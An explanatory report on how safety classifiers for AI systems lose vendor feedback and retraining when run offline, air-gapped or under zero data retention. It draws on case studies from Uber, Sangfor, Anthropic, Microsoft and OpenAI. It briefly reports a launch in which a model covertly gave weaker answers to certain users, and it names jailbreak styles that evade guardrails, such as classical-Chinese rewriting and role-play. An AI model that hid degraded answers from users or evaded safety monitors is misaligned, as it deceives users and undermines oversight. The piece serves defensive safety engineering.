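# Loss of vendor feedback loops when safety classifiers are deployed offline

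## Safety classifiers, telemetry and offline deployment

A safety classifier, or guardrail, is a model that labels an AI system's inputs and outputs as allowed or harmful. It is usually separate from the main model, but it can also be a small probe on that model's internal activity. The vendor, meaning the AI lab or security company that builds the classifier, keeps it current through a feedback loop in which people collect errors that turn up in use, label them, retrain the classifier and release a corrected version. This only works if the vendor can see some of the system's inputs and outputs. Hospitals, banks, law firms and defence agencies often want to run AI where the vendor can see none of this data, because their prompts contain patient records, client files or classified material. The classifier still makes mistakes there, but the vendor does not learn about them and so cannot correct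 them.

### From score to action

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy et al., 2026) describes the safety checks on Uber's customer-facing AI agents, which take requests in ordinary language and act on them with the company's tools. An input check screens each request. If the request passes, the agent acts on it and drafts a response, which an output check screens before the user sees it. The user waits while both checks run, so Uber wants 90% of checks to finish within 100 milliseconds.

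Many classifiers compute a score and then derive a verdict from it. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guardrail for Bangla-language models, uses a classifier that gives each prompt a probability of being unsafe. If that probability is 0.43 or higher, the system refuses the prompt. If it is lower but no label has a probability above 0.55, the system sends the prompt to review. It allows all other prompts.

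The cut-off of 0.43, called the threshold, is a choice. The developers also keep a setting of 0.35 for uses where catching more harmful inputs matters most. With the same classifier, a prompt that scores 0.40 is refused at a threshold of 0.35 but not at 0.43. Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of harmful inputs that the classifier catches, but it also tends to raise the false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that the classifier wrongly flags. Raising recall without raising the false-positive rate requires a better classifier.

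A classifier's flag can trigger responses other than refusal. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a fallback in which a less capable model answers when a classifier flags a biology question sent to Claude Fable 5. A flag from a classifier that uses little compute can also trigger a second, quite different kind of classifier that uses more.

A text classifier is a second language model that reads the conversation. A probe reads no text at all. As the main model works through each token (a word or piece of a word), it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and the probe does a short sum on them:

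p = σ(w · ψ + b)

Here ψ stands for the activations, w and b are weights learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability that the exchange is harmful. The main model has already computed the activations, so the sum adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters takes roughly 8 billion.

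In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic, a probe scores every exchange and escalates those above a threshold to a text classifier. The final score gives the probe and the classifier nearly equal weight. During a month-long trial on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%. So many false alarms were acceptable at the first stage because an escalation doesn't affect the user.

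At a private site, an operator can put a text classifier in front of almost any model. A probe needs access to the model's internals and works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so a site that changes its main model also needs a new probe.

### Wrong flags and misses

This example assumes that 100 out of 100,000 prompts are harmful. The error rates come from Microsoft's *AI Guardrails Implementation in a Disconnected Environment*, in which engineers tested Llama-Guard-3-1B, a small classifier that Meta offers for download. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.61% of harmless inputs and missed 19% of harmful ones.

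| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 81 (true positives) | 19 (false negatives, or misses) | 100 |
| Harmless | 609 (false positives) | 99,291 (true negatives) | 99,900 |
| Total | 690 | 99,310 | 100,000 |

Nearly nine in ten flags are false alarms, so anyone who reviews the flags will quickly find mistakes by the classifier. The 19 misses are among the 99,310 prompts that passed, about one in every 5,200, and have the same "allowed" label as the rest.

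Users' incentives make the imbalance worse. A Fable user whose question triggers a classifier sees a notice, and the reply is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. The user can then press a feedback button, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that reports of wrongly blocked requests help the company narrow the safeguards. A user who wanted a harmful answer and got it past the classifier has no reason to report it.

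The totals don't show how many attacks the guardrail missed, either. Pal and colleagues warn that a guardrail's allow and block rates are not estimates of its error rates. A falling block rate could mean fewer attacks or more successful ones. To tell which, someone has to sample interactions, including allowed ones, and judge each independently of the guardrail's decision.

Users can easily notice wrong flags only if the designers make flags visible. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, it gave weaker answers to requests that looked like cutting-edge AI development, without telling users. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports a backlash from researchers, who objected that users could get a deliberately worse answer without knowing it. A user flagged by mistake would have had nothing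 specific to complain about. Anthropic apologised and made the intervention visible.

Vendors may still prefer to block benign requests, which users can see, than to miss harmful ones, which can go undetected. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including a "safety margin" of questions that were very likely benign, because it reasoned that missing a harmful biology request could be catastrophic. Two months later, a retrained classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests.

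A classifier's published error rates are also a less reliable guide to its performance at a given site than they seem. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a larger version of the classifier in the table, caught 62% of harmful inputs in Microsoft's test, with 0.2% false positives. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a study of runtime safety for AI agents, reports that the same model caught 85% of one hand-picked set of violations and 54% of a set of attempts to hijack an agent, with false positive rates of 9% and 10%. The study's explanation is that a classifier built to detect harmful content carries over only partly to other violations. A hospital or bank that wants to know its miss rate has to measure it on its own traffic.

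### What telemetry can carry

Telemetry is the usage data that a deployed system sends back to its vendor. The most complete telemetry includes prompts and responses. More limited forms contain only the classifier's scores, a record of which items it flagged and in what category, or counts. Telemetry can also include appeals from users who think the classifier made a mistake.

Uber builds and runs its own guardrail, so its telemetry can stay inside the company. Its routine metrics still leave out raw prompts and responses. For every interaction, the system logs the decision, the agent, the policy version, the time taken and the outcome. When engineers need content for debugging, they keep a sample, strip or redact it, restrict who can open it and delete it after a set period.

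The usage record that Microsoft specifies for AI services running without an internet connection contains only a meter name and a quantity, which is enough for billing. Microsoft also offers its content-safety classifier as software that customers run on their own machines, but the standard version must stay connected to Microsoft's cloud for metering. A connection to the vendor therefore need not carry any data that the vendor could use to improve the classifier.

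How much a vendor can learn depends on where in this range the data falls. Counts may show that something changed. Scores might show that more inputs are landing near the threshold, but not which side of it they belong on. Only content lets a reviewer decide whether a flag was right. An appeal includes a verdict from the person affected, but people appeal against flags, so a vendor that relied on appeals would learn a lot about false positives and almost nothing about misses.

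### Why some sites keep it inside

Customers withhold content mostly because of ordinary duties to protect it. Hospitals must protect patient records, and banks must protect customers' accounts. Lawyers owe their clients confidentiality, and showing a client's file to an outsider can endanger legal privilege. Defence agencies may not put classified material on networks without clearance for it. Customers may qualify for Microsoft's offline software on several grounds, including a strict rule against sending any kind of data back to the cloud. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) also lists reasons other than secrecy for running AI locally, including cost, speed and freedom to choose a model.

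The conflict is sharper for safety classifiers than for most software, because the prompts most useful for retraining will often be among those that the customer has the strongest duty to withhold. For example, a hospital pharmacist might ask how much of a drug would kill a patient of a certain weight with failing kidneys. A classifier could easily misclassify that question, so the vendor would like to have it, but it is also part of someone's medical history. The same problem arises with a lawyer's questions about a client's alleged fraud.

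Offline deployment covers any arrangement in which the vendor receives no content. Its strictest form is the air gap. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines this as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection, where data crosses only by hand and under human control. The glossary's example is a person carrying a disk across a room. Data can therefore still cross an air gap, but someone must decide to make each transfer and carry it out. If the two sides have different security levels, the transfer may also involve reclassifying the data.

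A Microsoft design record, a short document in which engineers note what they decided and why, describes choosing a classifier for an offline site. The site had no internet access, which ruled out Microsoft's own cloud moderation service, and no data could leave. The engineers compared the two Llama Guard models and chose the smaller. It produced three times as many false positives as the larger one (0.61% against 0.2%), but it missed half as many harmful inputs (19% against 38%), answered in a median of 0.02 seconds and was easier to set up. That trade-off seems right for a site that no outsider can inspect, since nobody would find the missed inputs later.

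The evidence behind the choice was thin, however. The main test set was AgentHarm, a public benchmark of 416 rows covering areas such as fraud, drugs and cybercrime, and the engineers used a further curated set to find misses. They list more test data, more languages and possibly some fine-tuning as future work. The design includes no way to report errors found at the site to the classifier's maintainers or to send a corrected version back.

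Besides Llama Guard, customers in this position can use a version of Microsoft's classifier that can run disconnected, introduced in *Announcing the public preview of Hybrid Azure AI Content Safety (AACS)* (Xing, 2024). Microsoft still lists this version as a preview and must approve offline use. It gives the site a classifier backed by a commercial vendor, but Microsoft still cannot see how the classifier performs there.

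### Two separate losses

Cutting the connection does two kinds of damage, and they fall on different people.

A site that runs a safety classifier offline stops receiving corrections from the vendor. Microsoft says disconnected systems cannot rely on live cloud detection, policy updates or revocation, which is the power to withdraw trust from a component after its release. Even connected customers sometimes wait for updates. Anthropic released its August 2026 biology update first on its own apps and platform, with the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. At an air-gapped site, the old classifier stays in place until someone carries in a new one.

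Everyone else also stops learning from attacks on the offline site. Within Uber, for example, all agents share a central list of known attack patterns, so a pattern discovered through one agent protects the others. If one agent were cut off from the rest, it could encounter new attacks without any of them being added to the list.

Either loss can occur without the other. An air-gapped site that imports a new classifier every few months limits how outdated its protection becomes, but still sends the vendor no data. A cloud customer with zero data retention, under which the provider processes each request but does not store it afterwards, can always have the newest classifier and still leave the vendor no prompts to study. A hospital that isolates its system can weigh staler protection against its patients' privacy, because both are its own concern, but it has little reason to consider what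 other hospitals lose when the vendor cannot learn from its data.

Some vendors refuse to deploy offline so that they can keep the connection. When OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to supply AI for classified work at the US Department of War, it limited the deal to the cloud and declined to put models on edge devices (hardware in the field). *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons: models on such devices might power autonomous weapons, and a cloud deployment lets the company keep running and updating its own classifiers, with security-cleared staff involved. Those terms deal with the first loss, but OpenAI does not say whether it may use what its staff learn from classified traffic to improve the classifiers that protect its other customers.

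## How live traffic becomes a better classifier

Until April 2026, Sangfor Technologies, a security company in Shenzhen, updated its guardrail by hand. When its blue team, the staff who defend the product against attacks, discovered a new threat, analysts assessed it, annotators labelled fresh data, and engineers retrained and deployed the classifier. Each threat took between a few days and a couple of weeks to process, and the team could handle only three or four a month.

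The company has since automated most of this work with SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), which runs behind a guardrail that screens live customer traffic. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole feedback loop.

The guardrail is a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters. It labels each request or exchange as harmful or harmless, assigns it a category and writes a short justification. Sangfor trained the starting version, v0, on about 200,000 Chinese and English records and deployed it on 30 March 2026. Ming and colleagues follow six updates in detail, from v1 to v6.

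### Noticing a failure

Sangfor's guardrail fails in two main ways. Sometimes a familiar harmful request is written in an unfamiliar form, such as classical Chinese. At other times the wording is ordinary but the topic is new to the classifier. For example, a question about which staking system suits a dice game doesn't look like an attack, and v0's training data did not include gambling as a category of harm.

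Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection of jailbreak techniques unreliable because the techniques vary so widely, so people on the blue team collect new ones from customers' reports, internal red-team exercises (practice attacks), recent preprints and security forums. Customers are also the main source of new topics to block. A bank, for instance, might notice that the guardrail is letting through requests for help with gambling.

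SESG adds an automatic search for topics that nobody has reported. It converts each conversation x into an embedding φ(x), a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then finds the 10 training samples nearest to the conversation and averages their distances from it:

s(x) = (1/10) Σ [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))]

The sum runs over those 10 samples x′. The cosine equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so a conversation that closely resembles its neighbours has a novelty score near 0. If the 10 cosines average 0.6, the score is 0.4.

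To set the cut-off, SESG scores every training sample against the rest of the training data and takes the 99th percentile. It groups the conversations above the cut-off into clusters and sends a cluster to a human reviewer only if it has at least 30 members. The minimum size matters because about 1% of ordinary traffic would exceed the cut-off. SESG recalculates the cut-off after each update so that a topic the classifier has learned no longer counts as new.

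SESG needs the text of each conversation to compute this score. The score's practical value is hard to judge because Ming and colleagues do not report how many of Sangfor's new threats it found and how many came from customers.

A search for unusual-looking inputs can also miss an entire category. AdaptiveGuard, a system from another research group, retrains itself when inputs look unlike its training data. In Sangfor's tests, false claims about which country a city belongs to and confident but dangerous safety advice never triggered retraining, because both read like ordinary sentences.

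Another approach tests how a prompt affects the main model. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that separates a suspected jailbreak from the request it carries, attaches the jailbreak to several questions already known to be harmful, and checks whether the model answers them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this method missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks, more than the paper's trained detector missed. But it caught some machine-generated attacks that were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert analysts, because it raises too many false alarms to drive retraining alone.

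### Confirming it and gathering examples

At Sangfor, a person must confirm each threat before retraining starts. The blue team spends about two hours confirming the threat and writing an evidence package, which contains a description of the threat and at least 30 examples. The description also defines what counts as harmful. For gambling, coaching someone on how to bet or cheat is harmful, but analysing gambling for anti-fraud work or discouraging it is not. The later steps all rely on this definition, so a mistake in it would spread through thousands of training records.

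The human check also protects the loop from sabotage. If the system learned from traffic automatically, an attacker could send it misleading traffic. Ming and colleagues keep the check for this reason, although it slows each round.

Uber's guardrail team uses a more elaborate process to confirm errors, described by Pal and colleagues. A stronger model judges each sampled interaction without seeing the guardrail's decision. People then review the cases where the two disagree, plus a sample of those where they agree, because reviewers can find attacks that both models missed only among the cases where they agree. Uber also limits how many examples can come from any one source, so that a single persistent user cannot dominate the data.

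Some loops need far less human labelling. Piet and colleagues had people label one month of data, then retrained their detector every week on its own verdicts. Over ten months of data, this reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and worked as well as weekly retraining with human labels. This worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually, so each week's detector could still recognise most of the next week's attacks. The method fails on a completely new technique, because the detector labels it harmless and is then retrained on that mistake. The experiment also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it.

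### Thirty examples from one site or from fifty

The 30-example minimum makes the number of contributing sites important. Suppose that a new attack appears r times a month at each of n sites, and that the vendor needs m examples. The wait is then

t = m / (n × r)

With 3 appearances a month at each of 50 sites, the pooled data grows by 150 examples a month and reaches 30 examples in about 6 days. A single site would take 10 months to collect that many. Gathering the examples is by far the slowest part in either case, because SESG's retraining takes less than a day or so.

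Pooling also reduces the number of attacks that happen before anyone can respond. When the pooled data reaches 30 examples, the 50 sites have had an average of 0.6 attacks each. If attacks arrive independently, about 55% of the sites have not yet been attacked and could receive a fix before they are. If each site instead waited to collect its own 30 examples, there would be 1,500 attacks in total.

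These figures hold only if someone notices every attack and the attacks are spread evenly across sites. If reviewers recognised only one in five, the pooled wait would grow to 30 days and the single site's to more than four years. If an attack targeted one hospital's software and appeared nowhere else, the other 49 sites would contribute no examples.

Retraining can work with fewer examples than Sangfor's thirty. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a classifier could learn from a single example of each of six attack strategies. They had a language model write 1,000 variants of each example, aimed at different harmful requests, and fine-tuned an input classifier on the variants. Attacks that used the same strategies then succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. Modified versions of the strategies, which the classifier had not seen, succeeded less than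 1/15 as often. The average success rate was 12% without the variants and about 1.3% with all 1,000.

If one example is enough, the isolated site in the calculation waits about 10 days and the pooled sites wait about 5 hours. Pooling is still 50 times faster, but many organisations could accept a 10-day delay.

That one example is hard to recognise. Peng and colleagues assumed that a vendor could identify successful jailbreaks by analysing outputs after the user had received them, but at an offline site the vendor has no outputs to analyse. A reviewer also has little reason to investigate one strange prompt among thousands, but does have reason to investigate a cluster of 30 similar ones. Their method therefore reduces the amount of data needed for training, but not the amount needed to notice a problem. They also warned that rapid response suits harms that build up over many exchanges, and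 may be inadequate where a single answer could do great damage.

### Making the training data

SESG expands its 30 or more examples in much the same way, into about 4,000 records per threat, half harmful and half harmless. For a new jailbreak technique, language models infer rewriting rules from the examples and apply those rules to plain requests, drawn from more than 100,000 that Sangfor has already labelled. Each rewritten request keeps its original label. The models rewrite harmless requests too, so the classifier learns that classical Chinese is not in itself a sign of harm.

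For a new topic, the models write a different kind of harmless example, one on the same subject as the harmful records, such as a question about how banks can detect illicit transfers. If all the harmful records were about gambling and all the harmless ones were about cooking, the classifier could succeed by flagging every mention of gambling. Another model checks every record against the blue team's boundary and returns mislabelled ones for repair.

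SESG then selects the records that the current classifier can learn the most from. It runs the classifier eight times on each record and counts the record as hard if the classifier errs at least once or its average confidence is 0.8 or less. It keeps every hard record and a smaller number of easy ones.

Two of the threats show why this selection has to account for both missed attacks and false alarms. On requests for help with gambling, v0 caught only 43% of harmful inputs and wrongly flagged 18% of harmless ones. On role-play prompts, where a user asks the model to adopt a persona, it caught 97% of harmful inputs but wrongly flagged 67% of harmless ones. A vendor that heard only about missed attacks would have seen little wrong with v0's handling of role-play. After the relevant updates, the classifier caught about 98% or more of harmful inputs on both threats and wrongly flagged less than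 2% of harmless ones.

Sangfor measures such changes with F1, a score out of 100 that combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Training on the hard records alone lowered F1 by eight or nine points, because the classifier got worse at what it already did well. Keeping all 4,000 records worked about as well as SESG's selection, so the selection mainly saves computing time. The savings accumulate because every later round trains on the earlier data again.

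### Retraining, testing and release

In each round, Sangfor trains a new classifier from the original base model, using the data from all the rounds so far. This preserves what earlier classifiers learned, and if a round goes badly, Sangfor can discard it without affecting later versions.

The new classifier qualifies for release if its F1 on the new threat is at least 95 and its F1 on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than 5 points. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, SESG generates new data and tries again. Results in between lead to further training that focuses on the remaining errors and penalises misses more than false alarms. After two failures, the blue team takes over.

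A typical round takes 16 hours: 2 for the blue team's work, 5 to generate data, 3 to check it and 6 to train on eight high-end graphics processors. Two of the six rounds needed the further stage and took 24 hours. The same updates took 40 to 90 hours by hand. These figures exclude the time before somebody notices the threat, so they measure how quickly Sangfor can repair a known weakness rather than how long its customers are exposed to it.

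Uber takes more precautions between testing and release. Its engineers rarely retrain the classifier. Instead, they revise written lists of what each agent may and may not do, which the classifier reads along with each request. They cannot test a revision on the examples that prompted it, and they must keep near-duplicates and variants from the same attack campaign together, either in the examples used for revision or in those used for testing. Otherwise a revised list could pass the test because its writers had already seen the attacks.

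A revised list that passes then runs in shadow mode, classifying a sample of live requests without affecting users. Engineers examine the requests that the old and new lists classify differently. The new list then goes into limited use, and if it performs worse, Uber restores the old one. On Uber's own benchmark, one round of revision based on past errors raised detection of requests outside an agent's purpose from 83.3% to 93.5%, while wrong blocks stayed just under 4%.

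Shadow mode uses telemetry to show how a new version will treat the requests people actually make, before its mistakes can affect users. No collection of known attacks can replace this use of telemetry.

### What Sangfor's updates achieved

Between April and June 2026, Sangfor met 15 new threats and SESG closed 14 of them. At its old pace, the blue team would have handled six to eight. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. The language models that write SESG's training records are weak in such languages, so the records were poor and two attempts to close the threat failed.

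Ming and colleagues also compared the updated guardrail with eight others that stay fixed after release and range from 0.6 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives F1 scores. The last column shows the highest score among the eight on each test, which does not always come from the same model.

| Test | Sangfor v0 | Sangfor v6 | Best static guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Sangfor's live traffic* | | | |
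| Classical-Chinese rewriting | 72.7 | 96.2 | 93.4 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 99.1 | 27.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 99.2 | 88.8 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.2 | 84.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 58.0 | 97.0 | 78.4 |
| *From published attacks* | | | |
| Classical Chinese (2026) | 74.8 | 94.0 | 79.4 |
| Role-play (2023) | 82.2 | 97.1 | 97.8 |
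| Formal logic (2025) | 71.5 | 92.4 | 91.4 |

On Sangfor's own traffic, v6 beat every static guardrail on all six threats. Some of that lead reflects a difference in policy rather than better detection. Sangfor's categories follow the content rules of the jurisdiction where it operates, so a false claim that a Chinese city belongs to South Korea counts as harmful. Llama Guard, which Meta trained on a different list of harms, scored below 1 on that test.

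v6's advantage is much smaller on the published attacks, which make a fairer comparison. The best static guardrail roughly matched v6 on the attacks from 2023 and 2025 and fell well behind only on the one from 2026. This would fit static guardrails performing well on attacks that were public before their release and worse on later ones, but three tests are too few to establish a pattern. Piet and colleagues directly measured a decline on later attacks in a detector that they left unchanged. v6 held its level on the six general safety benchmarks, but at least one static guardrail beat it on five of them.

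The high scores also depend on the mix of test data. In the six tests from Sangfor's traffic, between 45% and 70% of the inputs are harmful, far more than in normal traffic. The three tests from published attacks contain only harmful inputs, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100 on them. Suppose the updated classifier had the same error rates on the earlier example's 100,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, as it had on the gambling test. It would catch 99 harmful prompts and wrongly flag about 1,500 harmless ones, and its F1 would fall from 98.6 to about 12. Real performance would probably be better, since Sangfor chose harmless test cases that closely resemble harmful ones, but finding out how much better would require measuring it on live traffic.

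### How Anthropic used live traffic to choose a design

At Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues compared four classifier designs that protect against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Paid testers attacked each design, and the researchers used live traffic to measure how often it would refuse users' requests.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses per million attack queries | Live requests refused |
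|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's team settled on the last design. It refuses about 14 more requests per 100,000 than the third, but costs an eighth as much to run, and testers found fewer weaknesses in it. The differences in weaknesses are less certain than they appear in the table, because they rest on 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries for the four designs, in order. The refusal rates come from far more data and also matter commercially. An earlier version of the system refused 0.38% of live requests, and Cunningham and colleagues say this rate and its computing cost limited its use.

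The team set the thresholds of the first two designs so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. On Anthropic's own traffic, however, the first design refused almost twice as many requests as the second. An organisation that installs a classifier with the vendor's threshold may also see a refusal rate higher or lower than the vendor measured.

Live traffic played a much smaller part in finding the attacks. Anthropic discovered the main weaknesses of its older design through deliberate testing. For the final design, testers spent about 1,700 hours on some 198,000 attempts, for rewards of up to $35,000. The training data was synthetic, generated from written rules about what to block. Cunningham and colleagues say that data more representative of production traffic could be a future improvement, so Anthropic reached these results without it.

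### How much depends on telemetry

A vendor that lost all its telemetry would therefore still learn about many new attacks. Sangfor's blue team reads preprints and forums, and Anthropic pays people to break its classifiers. Peng and colleagues recommend bug bounties and responsible disclosure, in which people report weaknesses privately to the vendor. Privacy restrictions prevented Piet and colleagues from testing their detector on AI companies' traffic, so they took most of their attacks from archived copies of a website where users posted jailbreaks and voted on them. A detector trained on that public material caught nearly all the attacks in their later data.

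These sources are best at revealing attacks that work in many places, because those are the ones people share or win rewards for. Forum users are unlikely to discuss a weakness in one bank's lending assistant, and no one publishes the thousands of harmless questions that a classifier wrongly blocks in a hospital. Telemetry is most valuable for finding these local errors and for checking whether a technique described in a preprint has reached real users.

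Even Sangfor's outside sources are useful partly because the company can combine them with its own traffic. The blue team may learn of a technique from a forum, but the examples in its evidence packages, most of its test cases and part of its pool of labelled requests come from production. A vendor without such traffic could still generate training data for a published attack, but it would find it harder to check that the resulting classifier didn't flag ordinary customers' requests.

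A vendor with access to traffic may still not notice its classifier failing. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month "classifier gap" and revised its past assessment of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. Cunningham and colleagues had already found during development that faults in the surrounding software could let attacks through even when the classifier worked. Some failures that people might blame on an air gap could therefore also go unnoticed when the vendor sees all the traffic.

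Outside reviewers may also miss such a gap, because they depend on what the vendor shows them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for the evaluation group METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of Anthropic's report, on the risk of misbehaviour by Anthropic's own models. They worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication but redacted nothing.

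## What each kind of private deployment cuts off

A customer can keep its prompts from a vendor by including a clause in its cloud contract, by running the software on its own machines, or by isolating those machines from outside networks. The table compares what the vendor can still do under five arrangements, from ordinary cloud use to a full air gap. In the first three, the customer's software sends each request to the vendor's servers through an API (application programming interface), while in the last two the classifier runs on the customer's machines.

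| Arrangement | See content? | See flags? | Obtain labels? | Test on live traffic? | Push updates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default API use, 30-day logs | Yes, for up to 30 days | Yes | Yes, from stored exchanges | Yes | Yes, at once |
| Modified abuse monitoring | Only while processing the request | Probably | Mainly from customers' reports | Can compare verdicts but not check them | Yes, at once |
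| Ordinary zero data retention (ZDR) | Only while processing the request | Yes at Anthropic, probably at OpenAI | Mainly from customers' reports | Can compare verdicts but not check them | Yes, at once |
| Self-hosting with a network connection | No | Only if the customer sends them | Only if the customer sends examples | No | Can offer them, but the customer installs them |
| Full air gap | No | Only by hand | Only by hand | No | Only by hand |

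The first three rows follow OpenAI's documentation on data controls and Anthropic's terms for zero data retention. The last two draw on Microsoft's rules for its offline software. Vendors say little about labelling and testing, so the entries in those two columns are mostly inferred from who holds the data.

The vendor loses most of its ability to learn at the second row, where the customer still uses the vendor's cloud, but it can update the classifier at will until the fourth row.

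### Thirty days of logs

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of most API traffic for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI reasonably needs the data to protect its services or other people. The logs can contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs, so reviewers could check a flag against the exchange that caused it and sample exchanges that no classifier flagged.

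The time limit matters most for rare attacks. If an attack appears three times a month across all of a vendor's customers, the logs will usually hold only about three examples of it. A team that wanted 30 examples, as Sangfor does, would need ten months to collect them, and would have to recognise each one and find grounds to keep it before it expired.

OpenAI also promises not to use API data to train or improve its models unless the customer opts in. It doesn't say whether this covers safety classifiers. If it does, staff who found a missed attack in the logs could not train on it and would have to write similar examples themselves. This limit is tolerable, since Anthropic trained its own classifiers on synthetic data, but even the most open arrangement in the table may not let the vendor train its classifier on customers' real prompts.

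OpenAI keeps no abuse-monitoring log of requests to its moderation classifier, which customers can call directly to screen text. This is true even for customers with no special privacy agreement. When a company uses the classifier to guard another vendor's model, OpenAI therefore has no stored record of the classifier's mistakes.

### Modified abuse monitoring and zero data retention

OpenAI offers approved customers two ways to keep their prompts and responses out of the logs. Modified abuse monitoring does only that. Zero data retention also stops OpenAI's main text services from saving conversations for the customer's later use. The choice affects which features the customer can use, but it hardly matters to a team trying to improve a classifier.

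OpenAI probably keeps the flags under both arrangements, because it describes classifier outputs as metadata derived from customer content and promises to exclude only the content. Anthropic says explicitly that under ZDR it keeps the results from its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy.

Flags without content help a vendor find suspicious accounts. If one organisation's requests suddenly produce hundreds of flags for weapons questions, the vendor can contact the organisation or cut off its access. These flags are much less useful for checking whether the classifier is right. In the earlier example of 100,000 prompts, the classifier raised 690 flags, of which 81 were correct. Suppose the vendor runs a new version alongside the old one, and the new version raises only 500 flags. The vendor can't tell from the total whether the new version dropped 190 false alarms, which would be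 a clear improvement, or all 81 correct flags and 109 false alarms, which would make it worthless.

Neither company's promise is absolute. OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps any suspected image for a person to review, even under ZDR. Anthropic can store inputs and outputs where it needs them to comply with the law or to combat misuse, and it requires limited retention and review for certain models, which it calls Covered Models. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw both privacy options from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice. Where it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may then store exchanges that its classifiers flag and have staff read them. (It also offers Private Safety Processing, a form of automated monitoring for ZDR customers who keep the data in their own storage.)

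An exception that covers only flagged exchanges lets the vendor's staff see which flags were wrong and correct the classifier. They still can't find the exchanges it should have flagged but didn't, because the vendor doesn't keep unflagged exchanges.

### Whose traffic disappears

The customers who choose these arrangements are probably not typical. OpenAI lets customers choose the region where their data is stored, but they need approval for special data controls to choose any region outside the United States. For Australia, Canada, Japan, India and several other places, they must have modified abuse monitoring or zero data retention. For Europe, they can also choose one of two arrangements under which OpenAI retains some content.

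A Japanese bank that wants its records to stay in Japan must therefore also take its prompts out of OpenAI's logs. The logs still include other Japanese customers' prompts, but the content OpenAI can study probably comes disproportionately from American companies and less regulated industries. Its classifiers could end up weakest in the languages and professions where they are already short of data. Sangfor's one failure in its first three months involved an attack in a language with little training data.

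Some customers may be giving up more than the law requires. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, generally requires a hospital to sign a business associate agreement with any vendor that handles patient records for it. Anthropic offers this agreement for services it has set up for the purpose and says those services don't need ZDR, although some uses of its coding tool do. OpenAI also lets healthcare customers send patient data through eligible services under arrangements in which it retains content.

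A US hospital can therefore often let a vendor keep some content without breaking HIPAA. It may still have good reasons to refuse, since stored prompts can leak or become evidence in a lawsuit, and a patient who confided in a doctor did not agree to help train a classifier. But a hospital should check whether the law requires ZDR before choosing it for that reason.

OpenAI also makes customers with either privacy option responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its policies, and for meeting any legal duties to moderate or report content. These customers must do this without knowing what attacks other customers have suffered.

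### Self-hosting and the air gap

With self-hosting, each site decides when to install an update, and a cautious customer may spend months testing it first. Several versions are then in use at once, and the vendor may not know which one produced an error that a customer reports.

A network connection makes it easy to send flags or examples to the vendor, but somebody has to decide to send them. If the software sends only billing records, as Microsoft's does, the vendor learns no more about the classifier's mistakes from a connected site than from an air-gapped one.

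An air gap adds work and delay to both imports and exports. A site that already imports other software on a schedule can add the classifier to that schedule with little extra work. Exporting reports will often be harder, because they may contain the information that the air gap exists to protect.

### Claude on classified networks

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to deploy models on the US government's classified networks. Since March 2025, the Department of War has used Claude Gov, a family of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

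A contract dispute has made this one of the best-documented cases of a vendor being unable to see how its model is used. The Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 the Department formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, which excludes it from defence contracts. According to an official memo, Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. Anthropic sued, and to rebut that claim it had to explain how little of the deployment it can see or control.

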